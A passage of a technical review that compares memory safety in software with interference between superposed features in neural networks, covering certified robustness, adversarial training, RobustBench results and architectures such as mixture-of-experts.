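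Neither approach covers everything, and mitigation remains useful where removal is incomplete. An operating system has to communicate with hardware and older C code, so Rust lets programmers mark a block as `unsafe` and use pointers there that the compiler doesn't check. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. A buffer overflow in one of them, in the image library CrabbyAVIF, nearly became Android's first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust, but Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have prevented exploitation anyway, because it surrounds large allocations with guard pages, which crash the program if it touches them.

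Other unsafe code is less visible. Java, JavaScript and Python are memory-safe, but the software that runs them often contains a lot of C or C++. A malicious JavaScript program may be able to exploit errors in the browser software that runs it, even though it can't make an out-of-bounds access in JavaScript itself.

### Evidence that removal works

Memory errors used to account for most serious vulnerabilities. IT World Canada's *Switch to memory safe languages, NSA urges developers* reports, citing the NSA, that Microsoft attributed 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 to memory errors. According to CISA, Google's Project Zero recorded 58 flaws in one year that attackers used before the developer knew about them, and 39 of these were memory errors.

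Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory safety bugs fell from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and left most of the old C and C++ in place.

A falling share could also mean that other vulnerabilities had become more common, so the density of vulnerabilities is better evidence. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on one near miss in about five million lines. Even if Google had overlooked four others, the density would be 1 per million, a thousandth of the figure for C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat,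 since people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

In June 2025, the US agencies NSA (2025) and CISA jointly urged organisations to consider memory-safe languages where practical, without requiring them to rewrite all their existing code. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory-safety vulnerabilities. A CISA review from August 2026 goes further and asks developers to eliminate whole classes of weakness. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) explains that this also removes undiscovered flaws.

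Cost is the main obstacle to making existing code memory-safe. *It Is Time to Standardize* cites an industry estimate of about $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code. A developer willing to pay for an equivalent guarantee in a neural network would first need to know what to build.

### Memory safety as noninterference

In *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017) base their definition of memory safety on what a programmer can rely on, which is that a piece of code cannot affect, or be affected by, memory it cannot reach. They reject defining it as the absence of buffer overflows, uses of released memory and similar errors, partly because people disagree about which behaviours are errors.

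Their example is an image decoder that has no pointer to the program's window. In a memory-safe language, a programmer who knows only this about the decoder can conclude that it won't change the window. In C, the programmer couldn't conclude this, because an overflow in an image buffer might overwrite the window's data.

To make this precise, they define a small programming language in which a pointer consists of a block identifier and an offset within that block. A program can change the offset, but it cannot change the identifier or invent a new one. It can therefore reach only the blocks whose identifiers it already holds, blocks it can find by following pointers from those, and blocks it creates later. Any access outside a live block stops the program.

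Let $s_1$ be the variables and memory that a command $c$ can reach, and $s_2$ the rest. Suppose that $c$, run on $s_1$ alone, finishes with the result $s_1'$. Run on both parts together, it gives

$$[\![c]\!](s_1 \cup s_2) = (\pi \cdot s_1') \cup s_2 .$$

The permutation $\pi$ only renames blocks, so that any $c$ creates do not clash with those in $s_2$. Since $s_2$ is the same before and after, $c$ has not changed memory it cannot reach, which guarantees integrity. Since $s_1'$ does not depend on $s_2$, that memory has not affected the result of running $c$ either, which guarantees secrecy. Similar theorems cover programs that run forever or stop with an error. Together, the theorems give a form of *noninterference*, and their proofs were checked with the proof assistant Coq.

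Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, broke the secrecy half of this guarantee. An out-of-bounds read from one buffer leaked data from unrelated parts of the program, although the code appeared to handle only a harmless array.

No real system satisfies the full theorem. Memory is finite, for instance, so a failed request for memory may reveal to a program how much the rest of the system is using. If a language also lets programs convert pointers to integers, secrecy weakens further, but Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues prove that integrity still holds. If programs can turn any integer into a pointer, both secrecy and integrity fail. Memory safety therefore comes in degrees too, but one can still work out which part of the guarantee each weaker version keeps.

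One of these weaker versions is quite close to superposition, because in both the system has more things to keep apart than ways to distinguish them. Some systems label each region of memory, and each pointer, with a tag and check that the two match. To save time and space, they may have only 2, 4 or 16 tags, so several regions have to share one. The check misses an overflow from one region into another with the same tag. If a system assigned 16 tags at random, it would miss about one in 16 overflows into another region.

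### The matching statement for features

Let $V$ be the matrix of feature directions, so that features with strengths $a$ produce the activation vector $h = Va$. Let $r_j$ be the function that the next layer uses to read feature $j$. Noninterference for feature $j$ would mean that changing the other features never changes its readout:

$$a_j = a_j' \;\Rightarrow\; r_j(Va) = r_j(Va') .$$

For the dot-product readout, this holds for all $a$ and $a'$ only if feature $j$'s direction is orthogonal to all the others. A different readout can't avoid the problem when there are more features than dimensions, because some nonzero combination of features $n$ then satisfies $Vn = 0$. Adding any multiple of $n$ to the feature strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. If $n$ includes feature $j$, this changes the strength of feature $j$ but not its readout, so a readout unaffected by every other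 feature would also be unaffected by feature $j$.

No decoder for the pentagon can tell features 2 and 5 at full strength from a weaker feature 1, because the information needed to distinguish them is lost before the next layer receives the vector. A C program, by contrast, has enough information to tell a valid index from an invalid one, which is why bounds checks worked for C.

The argument doesn't apply to a feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others. Reserving a dimension for one critical feature could therefore guarantee noninterference for it, while the other features share the remaining dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues did roughly this in a toy classifier, and Madl removed most of one output vector's overlap in a language model. Each further protected feature would need another dimension.

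For the remaining features, one could settle for the earlier limit of $k\mu$ on interference, which holds while at most $k$ features are active and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues suggest a similar guarantee for programs, a quantitative form of noninterference that holds only while total memory use stays below a limit. An operating system can enforce the memory limit by refusing to allocate more, but a network can't easily limit its active features because it would have to count them from the same readouts that interference corrupts.

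The bound is also too loose to be very useful. If overlaps never exceed 0.05 and a readout can tolerate an error of 0.2, the guarantee covers only inputs with at most four active features. Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active SAE entries in the last stage of ResNet-18 on ordinary images, for which the bound on the error would be 6.3. Most of the interference presumably cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can prevent the cancellation.

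Applying either version to a real network also requires a list of its features. A memory allocator creates each block and records where it begins and ends. Training produces no such record, so a proof would have to rely on an SAE's estimated list, which could leave out the feature an attacker uses.

Even with an agreed list of features, somebody would have to decide which influences to forbid. An image classifier should assign a higher probability to "dog" when it detects a floppy ear, so "dog" in one layer should depend on "floppy ear" in the layer before. For memory, reachability separates permitted influence from forbidden influence, and the pointers a program holds determine what is reachable. In a typical network layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next, so everything would be reachable and the theorem would forbid nothing. A guarantee for features would need another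 way to separate useful connections from accidents of overlap. Olah and colleagues could do this in a toy model, where they knew what the network was supposed to compute.

### Certificates for the output

Researchers who want provable protection against adversarial examples have mostly avoided these difficulties by making guarantees about a network's output. A classifier $f$ has *certified robustness* at an input $x$, with radius $R$, if there is a proof that

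$$\lVert \delta \rVert < R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x + \delta) = f(x) .$$

Like a memory safety guarantee, and unlike a test with PGD, this proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also doesn't need a list of features.

One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the scores can change. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* of $L$ if moving the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ never moves the output by more than $L\varepsilon$. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, and no difference between two scores can change by more than $K$ per unit of perturbation. The answer then cannot change within a radius of

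$$R = \frac{M}{K} .$$

The pentagon classifier is small enough to certify by hand. For the earlier input, with evidence of 1 for class 2 and none for the others, class 2 scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.31 each, so $M = 0.69$. The difference between class 2's score and a neighbour's changes by at most 1.86 per unit of perturbation, which is the product of the attacker's gain (1.58) and the distance between the two directions (1.18). The certified radius is therefore $0.69/1.86 = 0.37$. The two far classes are 1.81 behind and allow a radius of 0.60, so they don't reduce it. The attack described earlier reached the boundary at exactly 0.37, so no larger radius could be certified for this input.

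Calculating $K$ exactly for a deep network usually takes too much computation. A faster method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, multiply these factors together, and then multiply by $\sqrt{2}$ to bound the difference between two scores. Each layer of the pentagon classifier has a factor of 1.58, which gives $K = 1.58 \times 1.58 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.54$. The table compares the results with those for a classifier with orthogonal features.

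| Classifier and method | Margin | Largest change per unit | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, exact calculation | 0.69 | 1.86 | 0.37 |
| Pentagon, layer by layer | 0.69 | 3.54 | 0.20 |
| Orthogonal features, evidence of 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Orthogonal features, evidence of 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

With two layers, the layer-by-layer method certifies just over half of the true radius. With 20 layers that each stretch vectors by up to 1.5, the bound would be more than 3,000 per unit, and the certificate would be almost useless. Networks designed for this kind of certification therefore keep each layer's factor close to 1, which limits what they can learn.

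*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the layers at all. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under this noise. An attacker who shifts the input by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does the most damage if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, and even then the winning class keeps a probability of

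$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the answer cannot change, as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the certified radius is about 0.50. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because $p$ can only be estimated by sampling, and a good estimate may take 100,000 runs of the network for one image. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

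Smoothing works on large image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

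A radius of 0.5 is small. The invisible change described earlier, 1/255 to every number in a 224-by-224 colour image, is a perturbation of length 1.5, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each number by only a third of one brightness level. Bounds checks have no equivalent limit, since they stop overflows of any size.

Certificates also provide little information about superposition. In the table, the pentagon classifier has a larger exact radius (0.37) than the orthogonal classifier with fainter evidence (0.28), although only the pentagon classifier has overlapping features. Overlap reduces the radius, all else being equal, but so does a small margin or an encoder that magnifies small changes, so the radius alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

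One could instead certify the readout of an individual feature. In the pentagon, a perturbation of length 0.3 can move feature 1's readout by at most 0.47. But this limit covers both real changes to feature 1 and interference from the other four features, and only the interference would count as a violation. As before, separating the two requires knowing the features.

These certificates apply only to small changes to an input, so they don't cover some interference. Wilkinson and Anley's drawing of a 3 mixed with a 0 isn't close to any normal digit, so a certificate for normal digits wouldn't apply to it. Madl's student models could have had valid certificates and still been affected, because the overlap affected them through their training.

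## Training methods that change superposition

Training can change how many features a network represents and how much they overlap, unlike a certificate, which only shows how large a perturbation a finished network can withstand. Adversarial training, the best-studied method, reduces superposition in toy models but has mixed effects in larger networks. It makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't stop them, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

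### Why adversarial training could penalize overlap

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average error on the training data. Adversarial training reduces the average error under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right].$$

For each training example, the inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches, usually with PGD, for the permitted perturbation that raises the error most. The outer step then changes the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed examples. The search restarts after every update because the old perturbations may not work against the new weights. With ten PGD steps per search, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

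Overlap between features adds little to the loss in ordinary training because sparse features rarely occur together. Adversarial training removes this advantage, since its inner search can add several overlapping features to every training example.

The damage it can do grows with superposition. Suppose $d$ unit directions are evenly spread in $m$ dimensions, and ignore the ReLU and the bias. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the activation vector by up to $\sqrt{d/m}\,\varepsilon$, and reading out all the features multiplies this by $\sqrt{d/m}$ again. The full list of readouts can therefore change by

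$$\frac{d}{m}\,\varepsilon,$$

which is 2.5ε for the pentagon and ε for orthogonal features. The outer step can reduce this error by dropping features, shortening their directions or rearranging them. Gorton and Lewis offer a similar intuition, that ordinary training minimizes average interference and adversarial training minimizes the worst case.

The adversarial training objective has no term for overlap between features. It penalizes whatever the inner search finds, which could equally be a weak feature or an encoder that magnifies small changes. Even if superposition falls, that may be a side effect of fixing something else.

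### Toy models drop features

Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of their 100-feature toy models, giving equal weight to errors on clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained ones and were harder to attack. In one pair they compared in detail, the ordinarily trained model had about twice as much interference between features on average.

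A model could achieve that reduction by representing fewer features. If it dropped 30 of its 100 features and left the rest unchanged, only about half of the original pairs would still overlap, so the average over all pairs would also fall by about half. This may be roughly what happened, since the two kinds of model arranged their features in very similar ways. However, the adversarially trained models were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so training probably also improved the arrangement or the biases.

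Elimadi also found that adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training when all 100 features had the same range of values. This was true at each of four sparsities between 78 and 90 percent, a range he chose because the two methods differed consistently there. Both kinds of model dropped most features at 70 percent sparsity and below, and kept them all at 98 percent and above.

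His result with strong and weak features, in which adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, depends much more on his choices. The strong features were 30 times as large, so each one counts 900 times as much as a weak one in the squared-error training loss. All 70 weak features together account for about 0.3 percent of the average squared size of an input. A model could drop them all with almost no increase in its training loss, and an attacker could then no longer use them.

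Elimadi acknowledges that the outcome can be sensitive to this ratio. The experiment with equal features suggests that adversarial training can reduce the number of features even without such a gap, but the clean split between 30 and 70 probably comes from the amplitudes. A more informative experiment would give all features the same strength and vary only their overlap.

He also reports that dropped features had more harmful interference than surviving ones. He counts a feature as dropped if its direction is shorter than 0.01, then rescales all directions to the same length before comparing them. A dropped feature's direction may be little more than a remnant of training, so its angle to the others is weak evidence of why the model dropped it.

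Even in this favourable case, the adversarially trained model used superposition, representing 30 features in 20 dimensions, or 1.5 per dimension.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18 and GPT-2

Nobody can count the features in real networks directly, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well SAEs could reconstruct the activations. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with four attack sizes, including zero. When each SAE could use only 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time, it reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

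They reason that superposition makes an SAE's task harder because there are more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and the SAE confuses features whose directions overlap. They could think of no change in a network other than reduced superposition that would lower the SAE's error.

One possible explanation is that the network uses fewer dimensions. Activations that vary along fewer directions are easier to reconstruct, but fitting features into fewer dimensions increases their overlap, as Stevinson and colleagues found when they raised weight decay. Lower SAE error could therefore accompany either less or more superposition.

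A language-model experiment has the same ambiguity. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once normally and several times with adversarial training. The attacks changed the vectors that represent the input tokens, which an attacker who can send only text cannot do directly. An attack raised prediction loss by 0.36 in the most robust version and by 1.64 in the normal version.

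The SAE's reconstruction error was 2.65 percent lower for the robust model. On a task that requires working out which of two named people a sentence refers to, the robust model used 1,196 SAE features, 26 percent fewer than the normal model's 1,612, and both models were more than 99 percent accurate. On a second task, completing a range of years, robustness lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.44.

Elimadi also measured, without using an SAE, how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from the directions of most variation to those of least. The fall-off was generally steeper in more robust models, so the simplification is probably not an artefact of the SAEs. But a steeper fall-off means that activity is concentrated in fewer directions, which again is not the same as less overlap.

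The robust model may be easier to investigate, at least on the task with two names. Reproducing 95 percent of its behaviour took about 2,000 internal connections, compared with 16,000 for the normal model. At 85 percent the two models needed the same number, and at 70 percent the normal model needed fewer. The difference at 95 percent matters most because an investigator tracing a failure would usually want the more complete account.

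### Networks that gain features

Bereska and colleagues tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it often does the opposite. They too began with SAEs, but measured how widely a network's activity is spread over the dictionary entries. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of all the activation across many inputs, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

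If 100 entries are equally active, $F$ is 100. If one entry accounts for half of the activation and the other 99 share the rest equally, $F$ is only about 20. The measure therefore gives little weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. The researchers divide $F$ by the number of neurons, $N$, and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. In toy models, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the models' weights.

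They then trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 against PGD attacks of increasing strength, using MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes from two to ten and made the networks narrower or wider.

| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rose, to as much as double |
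| Three classes | Rose under moderate training, then fell below the starting level under stronger training |
| Ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| Narrowest single-layer networks (8 neurons or filters) | Fell, whatever the number of classes |
| Widest single-layer networks (512 neurons or 64 filters) | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
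| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rose to as much as four times the starting level |

The rows for two, three and ten classes describe digits and clothing. The reductions were larger for clothing, which is harder to classify, than for digits. When the researchers narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its usual width, the growth in its late layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues explain these results by how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. On an easy task with plenty of capacity, which they call the *abundance regime*, a network can add features that help it resist attacks. On a hard task, or with little capacity (the *scarcity regime*), it has to drop some features. The results for different widths support this best, because the task stays the same while capacity changes.

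The explanation is still fairly loose. Both regimes appear in a single ResNet-18, and nobody has a separate measure of a layer's spare capacity. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The researchers also can't explain why moderate and strong adversarial training can have opposite effects on the same network.

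### Whether the two results conflict

Different tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues' had to distinguish only the ten in CIFAR-10. The same architecture could lack capacity for the first task but have plenty for the second, so both results could be right.

The two measures can also change in opposite directions. An SAE limited to 32 active entries per input will have a low error if each input needs only a few features, but $F$ can still be high if different inputs need different features. A network that replaced a few widely used features with many specialized ones could therefore look simpler by SAE error and more complex by $F$.

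Neither measure captures overlap between features. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 20 features in orthogonal directions, and adversarial training increases this to 80, still orthogonal. $F$ could quadruple without any interference between features. This may apply to ResNet-18's late layers, since a network that sorts images into ten classes may have many unused dimensions near its output. The fourfold increase is relative to ordinary training, so it doesn't by itself show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

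The SAE's settings also affect the count. Training balances reconstruction error, which grows with the square of the activations, against a sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to them. If adversarial training made the activations larger, a fixed penalty would become relatively weaker and the SAE might use more dictionary entries, unless researchers rescaled the activations first, as Gorton and Lewis did. In another experiment, Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew. They recommend using their measure to compare networks, not as a literal count of features.

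Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much the findings really conflict. For now, the results of Bereska and colleagues are good evidence against the claim that robust networks always represent fewer features. They are weaker evidence against the interference account, because an attacker needs overlaps that affect the output, and a network could add features while reducing those overlaps.

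### Training for single-meaning features

Another approach trains each neuron to respond to one kind of thing, without using attacks. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such *monosemantic* features also make a network more robust. One of its methods modifies contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. The modified version allows no negative activations, so the dot product of two vectors can be zero only if no neuron is active in both. Training therefore pushes different kinds of picture onto different neurons.

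The benefits were large when the labels were unreliable. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's features, using 100 of the ImageNet classes and replacing 90 percent of the labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy was 48.1 percent with monosemantic features and 34.4 percent with ordinary ones. With correct labels, the accuracies were almost the same (66.7 and 66.8 percent). Monosemantic features also helped when the test images contained random noise or were sketches and stylized pictures instead of photographs.

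None of these tests involved an attacker. Wrong labels affect what a classifier learns, not how it responds to a perturbed input. Random noise is closer to an attack, but it mostly cancels across overlapping features. Since a rotation alone can make neurons monosemantic, the improvement may not come from less interference.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, using a toy task of deciding which of two features, $x_1$ or $x_2$, is larger. They compare a neuron that represents only $x_1$ with one that represents both features in opposite directions, as $x_1 - x_2$. The first neuron scores better on their measure of how well a neuron separates the two answers once at least a quarter of the training labels are wrong. This theorem probably reflects the measure more than it reflects superposition, because $x_1 - x_2$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is larger, so the second neuron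 always contains the right answer and the first doesn't. Checking the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ is still the best rule as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

### How robust the best classifiers are

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model among its downloadable models for each of three benchmarks, as of May 2026. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), gives the average loss of clean accuracy across all the listed models for which Bunzel found an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture.

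| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 59.7% | 78.6% | 8.5 points |

Ordinarily trained networks score 0 percent under the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so this is a large improvement. The CIFAR-10 record may be slightly higher than the table shows, because Bunzel gives 75.3 percent for a model that Croce and colleagues list at 73.1 percent.

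An attacker can still change the answer on about 21 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that these models classify correctly, 24 percent on ImageNet and 43 percent on CIFAR-100. These are minimum figures, because a better attack might fool the models more often. Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best listed accuracy under attack rose from 59.5 percent in 2019 to 65.9 percent in 2020, then took four more years to reach 73.7 percent.

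Comparing models with different architectures can understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses on clean images. On ImageNet, the most robust model is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 (78.6 against 76.5 percent on clean images), but it has a different and more recent architecture. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91 percent. His averages for identical architectures are a better measure of the loss, although they include older methods and cover only ten models on CIFAR-100.

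If Gorton and Lewis are right that robust networks lose accuracy because less superposition means less capacity, extra capacity should help, and it seems to. With one training method from 2023, using a larger network of the same type raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 67.3 to 70.7 percent under attack and from 92.4 to 93.3 percent on clean images. This is consistent with their explanation, but larger networks are often better for other reasons.

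Resistance to one kind of perturbation also may not extend to another. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues report 74.4 percent accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22 and 39 percent for three adversarially trained ones. The fog was not chosen by an attacker, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. But it trains networks to resist a particular range of small changes, and some become more fragile outside that range.

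On this evidence, adversarial training lowers the rate of successful attacks without removing their cause, which makes it more like a stack canary than a bounds check. It clearly reduces superposition in toy models but doesn't eliminate it. In deep networks, researchers can't yet tell whether the overlaps that attackers use have shrunk, have moved to other layers, or were never the main problem. Developers can reasonably use adversarial training to make attacks harder, but not as evidence that a network is free of interference.

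## Architectures with less superposition, and what they cost

Developers can also try to reduce superposition by changing a network's architecture. Several designs reduce it in small models, and one also improves accuracy. There is much less evidence that these designs make networks harder to attack, and giving every feature its own direction in a large model would take an enormous amount of compute. Reserving directions for a few important features would take little compute, but it would protect only some kinds of decision.

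### Wider layers

The most direct remedy for a shortage of dimensions is to add more. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions, so it would have to be about 31 times as wide to give each token an orthogonal direction. A square weight matrix grows with the square of the width, so each one would be nearly 1,000 times as large. It would go from 16.8 million weights to 16.4 billion, about twice as many as the entire current model has.

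The network would have to be wide from the point where it first separates the features. Widening only the end wouldn't help, because Llama's list of token scores already has one dimension per token. The scores overlap because the network computes them all from 4,096 numbers. This calculation covers only the tokens, not the features in the middle layers.

Larger models may use their extra width to represent more features. Stevinson and colleagues expect this of language models because internet text contains a long tail of useful concepts. They cite evidence that larger models are only slightly more robust than smaller ones. Size helps more clearly when models are adversarially trained, but mostly against the type of attack used in training.

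A network's shape may matter as well as its width. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Hollard and colleagues, who compared designs for the narrow layers of small vision models. Some designs reduced interference, and one of these, the "NoDepth Bottleneck", also improved how ImageNet performance scaled under a tight parameter limit.

### Penalties for overlap

Another option is to keep the width and penalise overlap during training. If the columns of $V$ are the feature directions, a natural penalty is

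$$\lVert V^{\top}V - I \rVert_F^2,$$

which adds up the squares of all the overlaps, and also penalises directions whose length differs from 1. With $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, it can reach zero only if $d \le m$. Otherwise its minimum is $d - m$.

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum penalty is 3, and two very different networks reach it. One gives two features their own axes and drops the other three. The other arranges all five in a pentagon and shortens each direction to length 0.63. The penalty alone therefore can't make a network use orthogonal features instead of overlapping ones.

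It also requires the feature directions, which are unknown in middle layers. A developer could instead penalise overlap between the *neurons'* weights, but this wouldn't necessarily reduce interference between features. In the pentagon, the two neurons' weight vectors are already at right angles, and the five features still interfere.

### Running only some neurons for each input

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces a large block of neurons with several smaller blocks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each input and runs only the few with the highest scores. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition. An ordinary, dense network computes every neuron on every input, so the computation for a neuron reserved for a rare feature is usually wasted. If a network ran each neuron only when it was needed, a dedicated neuron would require no more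 computation than a shared one.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this prediction in a toy model, although Shi and colleagues later wrote, in September 2026, that they had found no direct test of it. The paper's dense network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and its mixture-of-experts versions divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

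The dense network had the most features per dimension, while the others tended to stay near 1. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately at every sparsity, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. In this experiment, the networks with less superposition performed somewhat worse.

The comparison among different numbers of experts is less certain because of how the researchers measure superposition. If $k$ experts run on each input and expert $e$ has weights $W^e$ and $m$ dimensions, their measure is

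$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}.$$

They describe $p_e$ both as the probability that expert $e$ runs and as its average share of the output. The formula is an ordinary average if $p_e$ is the probability, because the probabilities add up to $k$. But the shares add up to 1, so using them would make the formula understate superposition by a factor of $k$. Because $k$ is 1 with 4 experts, 2 with 10 and 5 with 20, this error could produce much of the apparent benefit of more experts. The comparison between the dense network and the one with 4 experts isn't affected.

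A mixture of experts could in theory avoid superposition completely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with a separate expert for every combination of features that can be active together. For 100 features with at most five active at once, this would take about 75 million experts. An attacker could also activate a sixth feature, and no expert would have room for all six.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, searched 12 models for single neurons that could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech. The best neurons in mixture-of-experts models generally did better than those in dense models, especially when the model ran a small share of its experts. Total size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the best neurons in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters, beat those in a dense model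 of about the same size.

This comparison favours the experts in one respect. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Neurons with a single meaning are also weak evidence of less interference, since a rotation alone can produce them. Features can also still overlap in the activation vector that all the experts in a layer read from and add their results to, which is no wider than in a dense model.

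There is at least one direct test of robustness. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, replaced every second feedforward block of a vision transformer with 32 experts, two of which ran on each image patch. The new network made fewer errors than the original under PGD attacks of many sizes.

However, the mixture-of-experts model was also more accurate on clean ImageNet images (82.2 against 80.7 percent) and used about 40 percent more computation. A larger dense transformer with similar clean accuracy was about as robust, but needed even more computation. The mixture-of-experts model's advantage could therefore come from being a better classifier in general. Puigcerver and colleagues didn't measure superposition. Their explanation is that experts can respond less steeply to changes in the input if each handles a different kind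 of data. On ImageNet, every network with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack, whereas we would expect accuracy to keep rising if each additional expert removed exploitable overlap.

The router also gives attackers a new target, since a small change to the input can switch which experts run. A stronger version of PGD changed up to about half of the selected experts in one layer. This did surprisingly little damage, probably because experts that the router scores almost equally compute similar things. These results cover one family of image models, and *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) still described research on the subject as limited.

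### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, add neurons but keep the number of nonzero weights fixed. They train a small dense network, split each neuron into several sub-neurons, and divide the original neuron's inputs among them. They then remove the smallest weights until the network has its original number of nonzero weights, and continue training.

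Their simplest task is to decide whether an input satisfies at least one of eight clauses, each requiring four particular inputs to be on. The table compares accuracy after equal training with and without splitting. The researchers kept each clause's inputs together in the Boolean task, but had to estimate which inputs belonged together in the image tasks.

| Task | Neurons before splitting | Accuracy without splitting | Accuracy with splitting |
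|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Boolean clauses | 8 | 78.7% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100, from CLIP features | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, from CLIP features | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% |

The gains are largest in the narrowest networks, as expected if splitting relieves a shortage of neurons. Random splits worked about as well as the estimated groups on the image tasks, but a random split reached only 88.7 percent on the Boolean task.

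A simple calculation explains why random splits help at all. Suppose each sub-neuron receives a random $1/\alpha$ of the inputs, and each clause needs $k$ of them. A sub-neuron receives all the inputs of two given clauses with a probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. Since there are $\alpha$ times as many neurons, the expected number of these collisions falls by a factor of

$$\alpha^{2k-1},$$

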